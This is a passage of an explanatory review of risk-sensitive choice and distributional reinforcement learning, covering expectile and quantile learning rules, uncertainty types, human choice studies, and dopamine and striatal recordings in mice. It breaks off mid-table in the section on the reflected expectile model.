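# Risk-sensitive choice from learned outcome distributions in animals and in safe reinforcement learning

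## Value, risk and what a learned distribution adds

Risk-sensitive choice depends on the spread of an action's possible outcomes as well as on their average. A bird makes such a choice when it prefers a feeder with small, steady meals to one with large but unreliable meals, as does a robot that takes a longer route to avoid a steep drop. Ecologists and psychologists study risk-sensitive choice in animals, engineers build it into artificial agents under the name of safe reinforcement learning, and some researchers in psychiatry use the same mathematics to model anxiety and depression. All three groups are now interested in algorithms that learn the probabilities of an action's possible outcomes, instead of only the average as the usual algorithms do.

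They share the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent (an animal or a computer program) learns what to do from reward and punishment.

### Learning an average

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and gets a reward, which may be negative, along with a new state. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions. The return is the total reward that follows a state or an action, and most formulations shrink later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

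G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Because the world is partly random, the same action in the same state can lead to different returns. Value is the expected return, the average over all those possible returns.

Value also depends on the policy. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses the example of a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where the reward is −100 for falling off, +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The squares beside the cliff have a high value for an agent that follows the best route, but a low value for one that moves at random, even when the goal is close, because it often falls.

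Many agents have a critic that estimates returns and an actor that chooses actions. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

The simplest way for a critic to learn a value goes back to the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner. The agent predicts a reward V, receives a reward R, and computes the prediction error δ = R − V. Then it moves the prediction a little way towards what happened:

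V ← V + αδ

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an option always pays 0.5, the agent begins at V = 0, and α is 0.2. The first error is 0.5, so V rises to 0.1. The second is 0.4, so V rises to 0.18. Suppose a different option pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and on four tries pays 1, 0, 0 and 1.

| Trial | Sure 0.5: δ | Sure 0.5: new V | Gamble: reward | Gamble: δ | Gamble: new V |
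|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The errors for the sure option shrink to zero as V approaches 0.5, but the errors for the gamble persist. When the gamble's V reaches 0.5, a win raises it to 0.6 and a loss lowers it to 0.4. Wins and losses are equally common, so V hovers around 0.5. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* that the rule settles at the mean because positive and negative errors balance there.

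When rewards come in a sequence, the agent can learn before it receives the whole return. In temporal-difference learning, it uses the same update but replaces R with the reward just received plus γ times its current estimate for the next state.

### Two options with the same average

A learner that stores only means records 0.5 for both the sure 0.5 and the even chance of 0 or 1, so it can't tell them apart. A learner that stores distributions puts all the probability at 0.5 for the first option, and half at 0 and half at 1 for the second. This second kind of learning is called distributional reinforcement learning. Researchers had long used return distributions for special purposes such as risk-aware behaviour, but Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that the distribution was of fundamental importance to reinforcement learning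 in general. An agent can always compute the mean from the distribution (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but it can't rebuild the distribution from the mean.

Lowet and colleagues note that an animal's needs can change, making a large uncertain reward preferable to a small certain one. An animal that has learned the spread of rewards may then do better than one that has learned only the average.

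"Risk" in this literature means variance, the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. The gamble's variance is 0.25 and the sure option's is zero. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian-like estimation in animals* warns readers not to confuse this meaning with the risk of predation. The standard animal experiment offers a constant reward against a variable one with the same mean. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (Garcia and Wikenheiser, 2025) gives the usual definitions, in which an animal is risk seeking if it prefers the variable option, risk averse if it prefers the constant one, and risk neutral if it is indifferent.

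A test of risk sensitivity needs options with equal means, because an agent that takes a sure 0.5 over an even chance of 0 or 0.8 may just be choosing the higher average.

These labels describe choices without explaining them, and they do not necessarily describe a fixed trait. Garcia and Wikenheiser let four rats move between two feeding areas, one with single pellets and a variable one with double pellets half as often. When the walk between areas took 5 seconds, the rats spent less time in the variable area. When it took 30 seconds, they spent about the same time in both.

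### Quantiles and expectiles

A learner needs some format for a distribution, and two of the most important formats are sets of quantiles and sets of expectiles.

A quantile is the outcome below which a given share of the distribution lies. If a feeder gives anything from 0 to 10 millilitres of juice, with every amount equally likely, its 0.2 quantile is 2 millilitres and its 0.5 quantile, the median, is 5. For the running gamble, every quantile below 0.5 is 0 and every quantile above 0.5 is 1.

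Expectiles, which *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces to the econometricians Newey and Powell in 1987, generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The mean is the point at which the total distance to outcomes above equals the total distance to outcomes below, once each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. To get another expectile, one weights the two sides unequally. The τ-expectile of a random outcome Z is the number e that solves

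τ · E[max(0, Z − e)] = (1 − τ) · E[max(0, e − Z)]

where E is the average. With τ = 0.2, a shortfall counts four times as heavily as an equal gain, so the balance point sits low. In the gamble it sits at exactly 0.2: the win is 0.8 above and the loss 0.2 below, and 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2. The arithmetic works the same way for any τ, so the gamble's 0.1 expectile is 0.1, its 0.5 expectile is the mean of 0.5, and its 0.9 expectile is 0.9. Every expectile of the sure option is 0.5. A handful of expectiles therefore separates the two options at once.

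Quantiles and expectiles respond differently to extreme outcomes. If the gamble's prize rises from 1 to 10, its 0.25 quantile stays at 0 because half the outcomes are still zeros. Its 0.25 expectile rises from 0.25 to 2.5 because expectiles depend on how far away outcomes are as well as on how many lie on each side. A learner can acquire either set through a small change to the rule V ← V + αδ that makes it respond unequally to good and bad surprises.

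### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the gamble is a toss of one of two coins, paying 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The first coin has landed heads on half of ten thousand tosses. The second is bent and has never been tossed, and its chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for either coin, so their payoff distributions are identical.

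If each coin is tossed ten more times and lands heads nine times, the estimate for the well-known coin barely moves. For the bent coin, the standard Bayesian calculation now gives a 10/12 chance of heads, or about 0.83. With the well-known coin, the agent faced chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much it learns. With the bent coin, it also faced ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the error in such an estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data.

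Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate ignorance without chance by asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but could look it up in a dictionary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also concede to sceptics that the distinction between ignorance and chance may not matter to an agent that must decide now, and only once. It matters when the agent can decline, wait, or act to learn more, as an animal at an unfamiliar feeder usually can, and as many machines can too.

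A distribution over returns captures aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the outcomes themselves, while a distribution over values captures epistemic uncertainty about what the average return is (*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, 2023). *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows what happens when an agent confuses the two. An agent might already know everything about two actions, one that always gives a reward of, say, 0.9 and one that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. It uses Thompson sampling, an exploration method that draws one plausible value for each action from the agent's beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Used correctly, the method picks the sure 0.9 every time, because there is nothing left to learn. But if the agent draws from the distribution of returns, half its draws for the gamble are 1, so it takes the gamble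 half the time. Each gamble gives 0.4 less on average than the sure reward, so the agent loses an average of 0.2 per step indefinitely.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An agent that tries the running gamble three times has a one in eight chance of losing all three. Its stored distribution may then have all its weight at 0, and the distribution doesn't record that it is based on only three tries. If the agent avoids the gamble from then on, it will look cautious about bad luck, when in fact it hasn't tried the gamble enough times to learn the odds.

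Uncertainty due to chance can't always be cleanly separated from uncertainty due to ignorance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently and for more purposes than two categories can serve. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that isn't due to chance remains however much of its usual data an agent collects, though a single observation from another source would remove it. A forager that visits only the left-hand feeder is in roughly this position regarding the right-hand one. This matters particularly for cautious agents, because avoiding an option prevents them from collecting the data that would correct their avoidance.

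### Where caution could come from

An agent can learn a whole distribution of outcomes and still be indifferent to risk. Early distributional programs played Atari video games up to two and a half times as well as the older program they modified, but Lowet and colleagues point out that they chose actions by the mean of each learned distribution, which made them risk neutral. They probably played better because predicting whole distributions forced their neural networks to distinguish situations that predicting only the mean would have lumped together.

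To choose between distributions, an agent needs a readout, a rule that turns each distribution into a single score. If the agent scores the gamble in the running example by its mean, the gamble ties with the sure 0.5. If it uses the 0.2 expectile, the gamble scores 0.2 and the agent is risk averse, while an agent that has learned the same distribution but uses the 0.8 expectile scores the gamble at 0.8 and is risk seeking. Safe reinforcement learning often uses conditional value-at-risk, the mean of a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, this mean is 0.

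Caution can also arise without a stored distribution. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes how perception can produce it. If the perceived size of a reward grows with the logarithm of its true size, a feeder that alternates between 1 and 9 seeds seems to give 3 seeds on average, while a constant feeder of 5 seems to give 5, although the true averages are equal. An ant that stores only the average of what it perceives will therefore prefer the constant feeder. In Jensen's cliff example, caution came from how the agent learned its values. He trained two agents that moved at random on some steps and stored only means. One learned values as if its later moves would be perfect, and it walked along the edge. The other took its own random steps into account and kept a safe distance.

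So a cautious choice alone is weak evidence that an animal or a program has learned a distribution of outcomes, let alone a pessimistic one.

Whether caution protects an agent depends on what the outcomes do to it. Suppose the sure option now pays 0.4. An agent that scores by the 0.3 expectile still takes it over the gamble, and gives up 0.1 per choice on average. If a zero only means a missed meal, the agent gains little beyond a steadier income, but if a zero can kill, the trade may be well worth making. The sure option can also be the more dangerous one. A small bird that needs 0.8 to live through the night will starve on a sure 0.5 but survive half the time on the gamble. Under what ecologists call the energy budget rule, a forager should tolerate more risk when food is short. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* recounts the first experimental support, in which Caraco and colleagues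 found that yellow-eyed juncos were risk averse or risk prone depending on their energy budgets. Support since then has been mixed. Garcia and Wikenheiser's rats grew more tolerant of risk when the long walk made food scarcer, which seems to fit the rule, though Garcia and Wikenheiser describe it as contrary. Their experiment is a weak test either way, because it used four mildly hungry rats that got extra food after each session.

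Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe a safety–efficiency trade-off. An agent that sticks to safe actions gathers reward slowly, and gathering it faster means incurring punishments. Where no harm is possible, the trade-off disappears and caution has no benefit. Evaluating a cautious agent therefore requires finding out what produces its caution (the distribution it learned, the readout, the way it perceives amounts, or lack of experience) and whether that caution prevents enough harm to justify the reward it gives up.

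## How unequal learning from good and bad surprises creates a distribution

A predictor that follows the rule V ← V + αδ settles at the mean because good and bad surprises move it equally. If it learns faster from one kind than from the other, it settles somewhere else. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier used this fact to make a learner sensitive to risk. They replaced the single learning rate with two, one for positive prediction errors and one for negative ones:

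V ← V + α⁺δ if δ > 0

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ ≤ 0

### Where one predictor settles

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A win produces an error of 1 − V and raises the prediction by α⁺(1 − V). A loss produces an error of −V and lowers the prediction by α⁻V. The prediction stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

p · α⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p) · α⁻V

Solving for V gives

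V = α⁺p / (α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

Only the ratio of the two rates matters here, so it is convenient to replace them with the asymmetry τ = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻). Dividing top and bottom by α⁺ + α⁻ gives

V = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

If α⁺ = 0.1 and α⁻ = 0.3, then τ = 0.25, and the even gamble between 0 and 1 has V = 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.375) = 0.25. At this value, a win adds 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 and a loss subtracts 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, so the two cancel on average. The same predictor values a sure 0.5 at exactly 0.5, because its errors shrink to zero and the unequal rates then have no effect. An agent that compares the two predictions therefore takes the sure 0.5, and it would also take a sure 0.3, even though the gamble pays 0.5 on average. Rates of 0.01 and 0.03 would give the same values, but the predictions would converge more slowly and fluctuate less.

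With these rates, the formula is equivalent to dividing the odds of winning by three and then valuing the gamble as an unbiased learner would. A 90% chance of winning has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so the predictor values the gamble at 0.75. A 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 27, so the value is about 0.04.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) proved that a broad family of such rules converges if the learning rates shrink gradually and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A cautious agent that stops choosing the gamble violates the second condition.

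### What the biased value means

An expectile is defined by this same balance between average rises and average falls, so the predictor settles at the τ-expectile of any reward distribution. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) connects this result to a theory of choice that the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991. In Gul's theory, a person compares each possible outcome with the value of the option and multiplies the weight of disappointing outcomes by 1 + β. That factor corresponds to α⁻/α⁺, so the predictor above has β = 2.

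Bellini and colleagues also prove that a disappointment-averse value equals the lowest average that an opponent could cause by multiplying the odds of any one event by up to 1 + β. In the even gamble, the opponent would triple the odds of losing, which lowers the average to 0.25. So an agent that knows the odds but learns faster from disappointments can value a gamble the same as an agent that distrusts its odds. An observer can't tell from choices alone whether an agent is averse to risk or unsure of the odds.

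*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the two-rate rule a heuristic because it has no formal correspondence to the exponential criterion long used in risk-sensitive control. The expectile result gives the rule an exact meaning, but only for a single decision. Over several steps, the bias compounds. If a coin toss leads either to nothing or to the even gamble, the agent wins 1 a quarter of the time, and the 0.25-expectile of the whole prospect is 0.1. A temporal-difference learner with τ = 0.25 first values the even gamble at 0.25, then uses that already pessimistic value as the prize in the first toss, which gives about 0.06.

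### From one predictor to many

Suppose that an agent has several predictors, each with its own pair of learning rates. All receive the same rewards, but each compares the reward with its own prediction. A reward of 0.6 produces a positive error in a predictor that has settled at 0.25 and a negative error in one at 0.75. Predictors with τ below 0.5 settle on pessimistic predictions, and those with τ above 0.5 settle on optimistic ones. Lowet and colleagues describe each predictor and its error as a loop, and note that some crosstalk between neighbouring loops does little harm if the neighbours have similar biases. Neuroscientists have looked for this arrangement among dopamine neurons.

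A small change produces quantiles instead of expectiles. The predictor ignores the size of the error and moves by a fixed step:

V ← V + α⁺ if δ > 0

V ← V − α⁻ if δ ≤ 0

The predictor now settles where α⁺ times the share of outcomes above it equals α⁻ times the share below, so a share τ of outcomes lies below it. With equal steps, it settles at the median. Expectiles generally lie closer to the mean than the corresponding quantiles. For a feeder that is equally likely to give any amount from 0 to 10 millilitres, a predictor with τ = 0.25 settles at 2.5 millilitres under this rule and at about 3.7 under the expectile rule.

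Both rules also follow from a standard machine learning method, in which the learner chooses a penalty for prediction errors and adjusts its prediction slightly after each outcome to reduce that penalty. Penalising the squared error leads to the mean, and penalising the absolute error leads to the median. Weighting the penalty by τ for outcomes above the prediction and by 1 − τ for outcomes below gives an expectile instead of the mean and a quantile instead of the median.

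The two codes store quite different things when a disaster is rare. The even gamble has the same mean, 0.5, as a trap that gives a reward of 1 with 95% probability and −9 with 5% probability.

| τ | Even gamble: expectile | Even gamble: quantile | Trap: expectile | Trap: quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −2.21 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.36 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
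| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |

Every expectile predictor reflects the disaster, but none of the five quantile predictors do, because the disaster occupies only the bottom 5% of the distribution and the lowest quantile predictor is at 10%. An agent relying on the quantile predictors would treat the trap as a guaranteed 1. Adding quantile predictors with τ below 0.05 would fix this, though they would need many tries to learn about such a rare event.

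Mahajan and Seymour group the two-rate rule with methods that penalise variance, and give as a limitation of the group that it treats good and bad uncertainty as equally undesirable. This is true of variance, but the two-rate rule distinguishes a rare prize from a rare disaster. A lottery that pays 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing has the same mean as the trap and the same variance, 4.75, yet a predictor with τ = 0.25 values the lottery at 0.17 and the trap at −0.36.

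Quantiles are easier to decode than expectiles. An agent that stores quantiles at evenly spaced probabilities can get a rough picture of the distribution by treating each one as an equally likely outcome, because quantiles lie closer together where outcomes are common. With expectiles, the agent has to search for a set of outcomes that would produce all the values it has stored. For the even gamble, it has to find that half zeros and half ones fit all five numbers.

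*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* shows that a program which skips that search and treats expectiles as outcomes loses the spread of the distribution as it passes estimates back from state to state. The even gamble's five expectiles, for example, run from 0.1 to 0.9. If the previous state's predictors learn from these as if they were five equally likely outcomes, the most pessimistic predictor settles at about 0.25 instead of 0.1. Each further step back narrows the range more.

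Rowland and colleagues tested the problem on a chain of 15 states with a reward at the far end and a small chance at each step of being sent back to the start. The naive program's errors grew with distance from the goal and with the number of expectiles it learned. Errors stayed low when the program began by searching for a matching set of outcomes. Quantiles don't pass back exactly either, but Rowland and colleagues proved that storing more of them can make their average error arbitrarily small.

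In 2017, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced a program that stored each distribution as a histogram with fixed bins. To update a state, the program took the next state's stored distribution, multiplied its values by γ, added the reward just received, and fitted the result back into the bins. Later that year, Dabney and colleagues replaced the bins with quantiles. Lowet and colleagues consider the quantile version more plausible for a brain because it only needs many simple predictors with different learning rates, while it is unclear whether neurons could implement a histogram.

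### Where the preference for risk is stored

A single biased predictor and a population of predictors can make the same choice for different reasons. In the single predictor, the dislike of risk is part of the learned value. A value of 0.25 could represent either the even gamble or a sure 0.25, and the agent stores nothing else to distinguish them. If the agent's needs change so that it should be neutral about risk, it must equalise its learning rates and relearn the gamble's value. With both rates at 0.2, about ten more tries of the gamble would remove nine-tenths of the bias on average, but the agent may never make those tries because it has been avoiding the gamble.

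A balanced population of predictors preserves the distribution, and the agent's risk preference depends on how it reads them. An agent that is short of food can use its optimistic predictors today and its pessimistic ones tomorrow without relearning. Averaging all five expectiles in the table gives the correct mean for the even gamble, but the result for the trap, −0.06, is too low because the pessimistic predictors fall much further below the mean than the optimistic ones rise above it. A risk-neutral agent should instead read the middle predictor, which is the mean by definition.

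Models of behaviour often use a single predictor with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, which has few parameters and is easy to fit to choices. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes it as a model for a three-option learning task, and *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) starts from the same two rates in its theory of lost optimism.

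### Do people learn this way?

The best-known test in humans comes from *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012). Sixteen people played coloured slot machines for money while their brains were scanned. One machine always paid 20 cents, and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. Of the other three, one always paid 40 cents and two always paid nothing. The players did not know the payoffs in advance. Of the 234 trials, 30 offered a choice between the sure 20 cents and the risky machine. On other trials only one machine was available, so even players who disliked the risky machine kept learning about it.

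Most players preferred the sure 20 cents, a few preferred the gamble, and many changed their preference from one session to the next. Niv and colleagues compared three explanations. The first was an ordinary learner of means, which can look risk averse after a run of bad luck. In the second, 40 cents could feel like more or less than twice as much as 20. The third was the two-rate rule. Adding a second learning rate significantly improved the fit for 14 of the 16 players, while adjusting how the money felt did so for only 6. The two-rate rule also fitted better than the second explanation for all but one player.

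Players who avoided risk also had relatively higher fitted learning rates for negative errors, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rates were fitted to the same choices they were meant to explain. The brain data are more independent. On trials with only one machine, Niv and colleagues measured responses in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain whose activity tracks prediction errors. Players whose brain responses were stronger for the sure machine than for the risky one also tended to choose the sure machine, with a correlation of 0.60.

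This is decent evidence that risk affects the values people learn, although sixteen players is a small sample. The evidence that unequal learning is the cause is weaker. Niv and colleagues found no matching asymmetry in the brain's response to outcomes, so any unequal weighting may happen later, when the brain uses the error to change its predictions. Their study also compared only models with a single value per machine, and a population of predictors with a cautious readout could have produced the same choices.

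Shen and colleagues used a harder task, in which 30 young adults played stockbrokers for 80 rounds of three decisions. At each decision they invested 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros, and the amount affected both the immediate gain or loss and which market came next. Consistently high investment led along a path that returned 90 per round on average, with a standard deviation of 14.9. Consistently low investment led along a steadier path that lost 9.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9. Late in the game, 17 players mostly took the high-investment path, 6 mostly took the low-investment path, and 7 had no clear preference.

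Shen and colleagues fitted a more flexible model than the two-rate rule. It raises the size of each prediction error to a power, with separate powers and multipliers for positive and negative errors. They scored it with the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Relative to an ordinary learner, their model scored −500.14, while a model that applied the same kind of curve to the monetary rewards scored −23.10. Transforming the prediction errors therefore explained the choices far better than transforming the rewards, which agrees with Niv and colleagues.

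The fitted powers were below 1 for most players, so doubling a surprise less than doubled its effect. A power of 1 gives the expectile rule, and a power of 0 gives the quantile rule, in which the size of the surprise doesn't matter. People in this task seem to fall between the two. But Shen and colleagues didn't report how the plain two-rate rule would have scored, so their result supports learning from transformed errors in general more than expectiles in particular.

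Risk aversion is also hard to isolate in this task, because the riskier path paid much more on average. Some players who kept losing money may have disliked risk, while others may never have worked out how the seven interlinked markets behaved.

### What a risk-neutral agent gains

The distributional programs that did so well at Atari games were risk neutral, and probably gained from having to distinguish situations with equal averages. Lowet and colleagues attribute this gain to how a neural network with several layers learns. The early layers turn the picture on the screen into an internal description, and the last layer turns that description into predictions. If one screen leads to a sure 0.5 and another to the even gamble, a network that predicts distributions must give different outputs, and its errors train the early layers to represent the two screens differently. The richer description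 can then help with other predictions, including those of the mean.

If this explanation is right, learning distributions shouldn't help a single-layer network estimate averages, because the network has no internal description to improve. Lowet and colleagues report that it doesn't help.

Whether a program learns expectiles or quantiles may also affect its performance. Rowland and colleagues ran their expectile program on 57 Atari games, and with 11 expectiles it achieved a higher average score than a program with 200 quantiles. They suspect this is partly because expectiles preserve the mean exactly, and both programs used the mean to choose actions. However, they ran each program only three times and left the explanation for later work. In 2020, Lowet and colleagues still considered it an open question whether animals also form better descriptions of their surroundings by learning distributions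 of reward.

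## What recordings show about distributions in the brain

The search for such a population of predictors began with dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain. These neurons fire at a steady background rate, but speed up when a reward is larger than predicted and slow down when it is smaller, so their firing resembles the prediction error δ. In the standard theory, they all signal roughly the same error because they all compare the reward with the same mean. If different neurons use different predictions, a single reward should speed up some and slow down others.

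### Dopamine neurons with different reversal points

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made for earlier studies. Mice received water in seven amounts (0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres) in random order. Before half of the rewards, an odour signalled that water was coming but not how much. The experimenters had genetically altered the dopamine neurons to fire in response to light, so they could confirm whether each recorded cell was a dopamine neuron.

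The seven amounts average about 5.6 μL. If a mouse values water in proportion to its volume, a predictor that follows the expectile rule settles at about 3.2 μL when τ = 0.25, 5.6 μL when τ = 0.5 and 9.0 μL when τ = 0.75. A reward of 5 μL then produces a positive error in the pessimistic predictor (τ = 0.25) and a negative error in the optimistic one (τ = 0.75).

For each of 40 neurons, Dabney and colleagues estimated a reversal point, the amount of water at which the response changes from below background to above it. Some neurons reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. A reward of 5 μL significantly raised the firing of 13 neurons and lowered that of 10. In one mouse, it raised the firing of 6 of 16 neurons and lowered that of 5. A neuron's reversal point in one half of the trials predicted its reversal point in the other half, with a correlation of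 0.58, so noise alone can't explain why reversal points differed between neurons.

Neurons with lower reversal points should also respond more steeply to bad surprises relative to good ones. Dabney and colleagues fitted one straight line to each neuron's responses above its reversal point and another to those below, and used the two slopes as α⁺ and α⁻. The resulting τ averaged 0.48, so the population was close to balanced, but individual neurons differed reliably. They took the slopes from one half of the trials and the reversal points from the other, so that the same noise would not affect both. Neurons with a higher τ tended to have higher reversal points (p = 0.00008), and this also held within the mouse with the most recorded cells.

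Each neuron now had a τ and a prediction, which together make up an expectile. Dabney and colleagues therefore searched for a set of 100 outcomes that would produce all the measured expectiles at once. The outcomes they found formed several peaks, as the real rewards did, but the same search on a simulated learner that predicted means didn't recover that shape. The match also got worse when they artificially shifted the asymmetries. They had limited the search to the range of rewards in the task, which helps, but the results were similar, though more variable, without that limit. Successful decoding shows that the firing contains information about the distribution, but not that any other part of the brain uses it.

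A second task varied the probability of a reward instead of its size. Three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of 3.75 μL of water. For a predictor with τ = 0.25, the formula for a win-or-nothing gamble gives these odours values of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.75 of a full reward. The 50% odour is then about 30% of the way from the lowest value to the highest, compared with about 70% for a predictor with τ = 0.75. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 had a significantly higher position for the 50% odour than the population average, and 9 had a significantly lower one. Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in all.

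Day-to-day changes in a mouse's expectations don't seem to explain these differences, even though most of the neurons were recorded in separate sessions. How much a mouse licked in anticipation of water didn't predict whether a neuron looked optimistic, and four neurons recorded simultaneously in one mouse also differed. Dabney and colleagues found similar variety in neighbouring inhibitory neurons that probably supply the reward prediction. They could decode the reward probabilities in this task too, but the evidence is weaker because they couldn't measure each neuron's asymmetry directly. They estimated it from the neuron's response to the 50% odour, using the relationship they had found in the first task.

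An earlier analysis of the same recordings had concluded that dopamine neurons share a common response function, but it used a different time window. Dopamine neurons respond to almost any reward with an initial burst, partly because of the click of the feeder, and Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds to exclude this burst. One shared curve explains 80% of the variance in the responses with the burst included, but only 40% without it. Dabney and colleagues had good reason to exclude the burst, but the diversity among neurons is much easier to see in the rest of the response than in the whole.

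### Variance in the striatum

Dopamine neurons send much of their output to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex where many models locate the learned predictions. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, tested whether striatal neurons carry information about the spread of rewards as well as their mean. Thirsty mice learned six odours. Two predicted no water, two predicted a fixed 4 μL, and two predicted either 2 or 6 μL with equal probability. The fixed and variable odours had the same mean, so a learner that tracked only the mean would give them the same value.

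The mice licked more for the rewarded odours than for the unrewarded ones, but equally for the fixed and variable odours. Their facial movements, whisking, pupils and running didn't reliably differ between the fixed and variable odours either. Any difference in brain activity between these two was therefore unlikely to reflect movement or a stronger desire for one odour.

In a January 2024 preprint, Lowet and colleagues reported recording 13,997 neurons in 12 of these mice. Activity differed most between rewarded and unrewarded odours. It differed less, and along a separate direction of population activity, between odours that predicted fixed rewards and those that predicted variable ones. Two odours that predicted the same reward distribution evoked more similar activity than two that predicted different distributions with the same mean.

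Each distribution had two odours because the brain could in principle tell odours apart by smell alone. Lowet and colleagues trained a program to distinguish one fixed odour from one variable odour by the neural activity they evoked, then tested it on the other pair. It did better than chance, so the variable odours evoked activity with something in common that didn't depend on their smell. The effect was strongest in the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. It came more from the pattern of activity across the population than from specialised cells, since fewer individual neurons tracked variance than expected from the responses to particular odours.

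So the mice had a neural code for variance but showed no preference for or against it. They may still have had one, because water arrived whatever they did and they never had to choose between a fixed and a variable reward. Licking may be a poor measure of which one a mouse would choose.

Lowet and colleagues also tested whether this code depends on dopamine. Before training, they injected a toxin into one side of the brain to kill dopamine neurons that project to the lower striatum. They then compared the two sides in five mice. On the damaged side, rewarded and unrewarded odours were as well separated as on the intact side, but fixed and variable odours were less distinct. The experiment doesn't show whether information about the mean survived because the toxin missed some dopamine neurons, because the damaged side received learned information from the intact side, or because the brain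 can learn means without dopamine.

Individual odours were also harder to decode from the damaged side, mainly because fixed odours were confused with variable ones. This is relevant to the idea that learning distributions improves how an agent represents its surroundings. Dabney and colleagues had shown this effect in a neural network that viewed pictures of birds and dogs. A bird always led to a reward of 1, and a dog led to −1 or 3 with equal probability, so both were worth 1 on average. A network that learned distributions came to distinguish birds from dogs, while one that learned means did not. When every dog began to lead to a reward of 3, the distributional network adjusted much faster. The lesion results are consistent with a similar benefit in mice, but if the toxin made odours harder to distinguish for some other reason, that could also have made variance harder to decode.

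### The reflected expectile model

Most neurons in the striatum belong to one of two types, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. Lowet and colleagues propose that D1 neurons mostly represent the upper end of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the lower end. Their model combines unequal responses in dopamine neurons with unequal learning in the striatum.

Each dopamine neuron compares the reward with its own prediction, and responds with slope a⁺ to positive errors and a⁻ to negative ones. The striatal neuron that receives this signal then adjusts its connections, with strength b⁺ after positive errors and b⁻ after negative ones. D1 neurons learn mainly from positive errors and D2 neurons mainly from negative ones, though both learn a little from the other kind. The two asymmetries multiply:

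τ = a⁺b⁺ / (a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻)

Suppose a dopamine neuron responds equally to positive and negative errors. A D1 neuron that learns three times as strongly from positive errors then has a τ of 0.75, and a D2 neuron that learns three times as strongly from negative errors has a τ of 0.25. If the dopamine neuron were instead pessimistic and responded twice as strongly to negative errors, the D1 neuron's τ would fall to 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The striatal neuron's prediction then returns to the dopamine neuron, which subtracts it from the next reward, so the prediction sets the dopamine neuron's reversal point.

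The "reflected" part of the name refers to D2 neurons, whose activity falls as their prediction rises. In the model it equals a constant minus the prediction. With a constant of 6, the three kinds of odour give:

| Odour | D1 prediction (τ = 0.75) | D1 activity | D2 prediction (τ = 0.25) | D2 activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fixed 4 μL | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 or 6 μL | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

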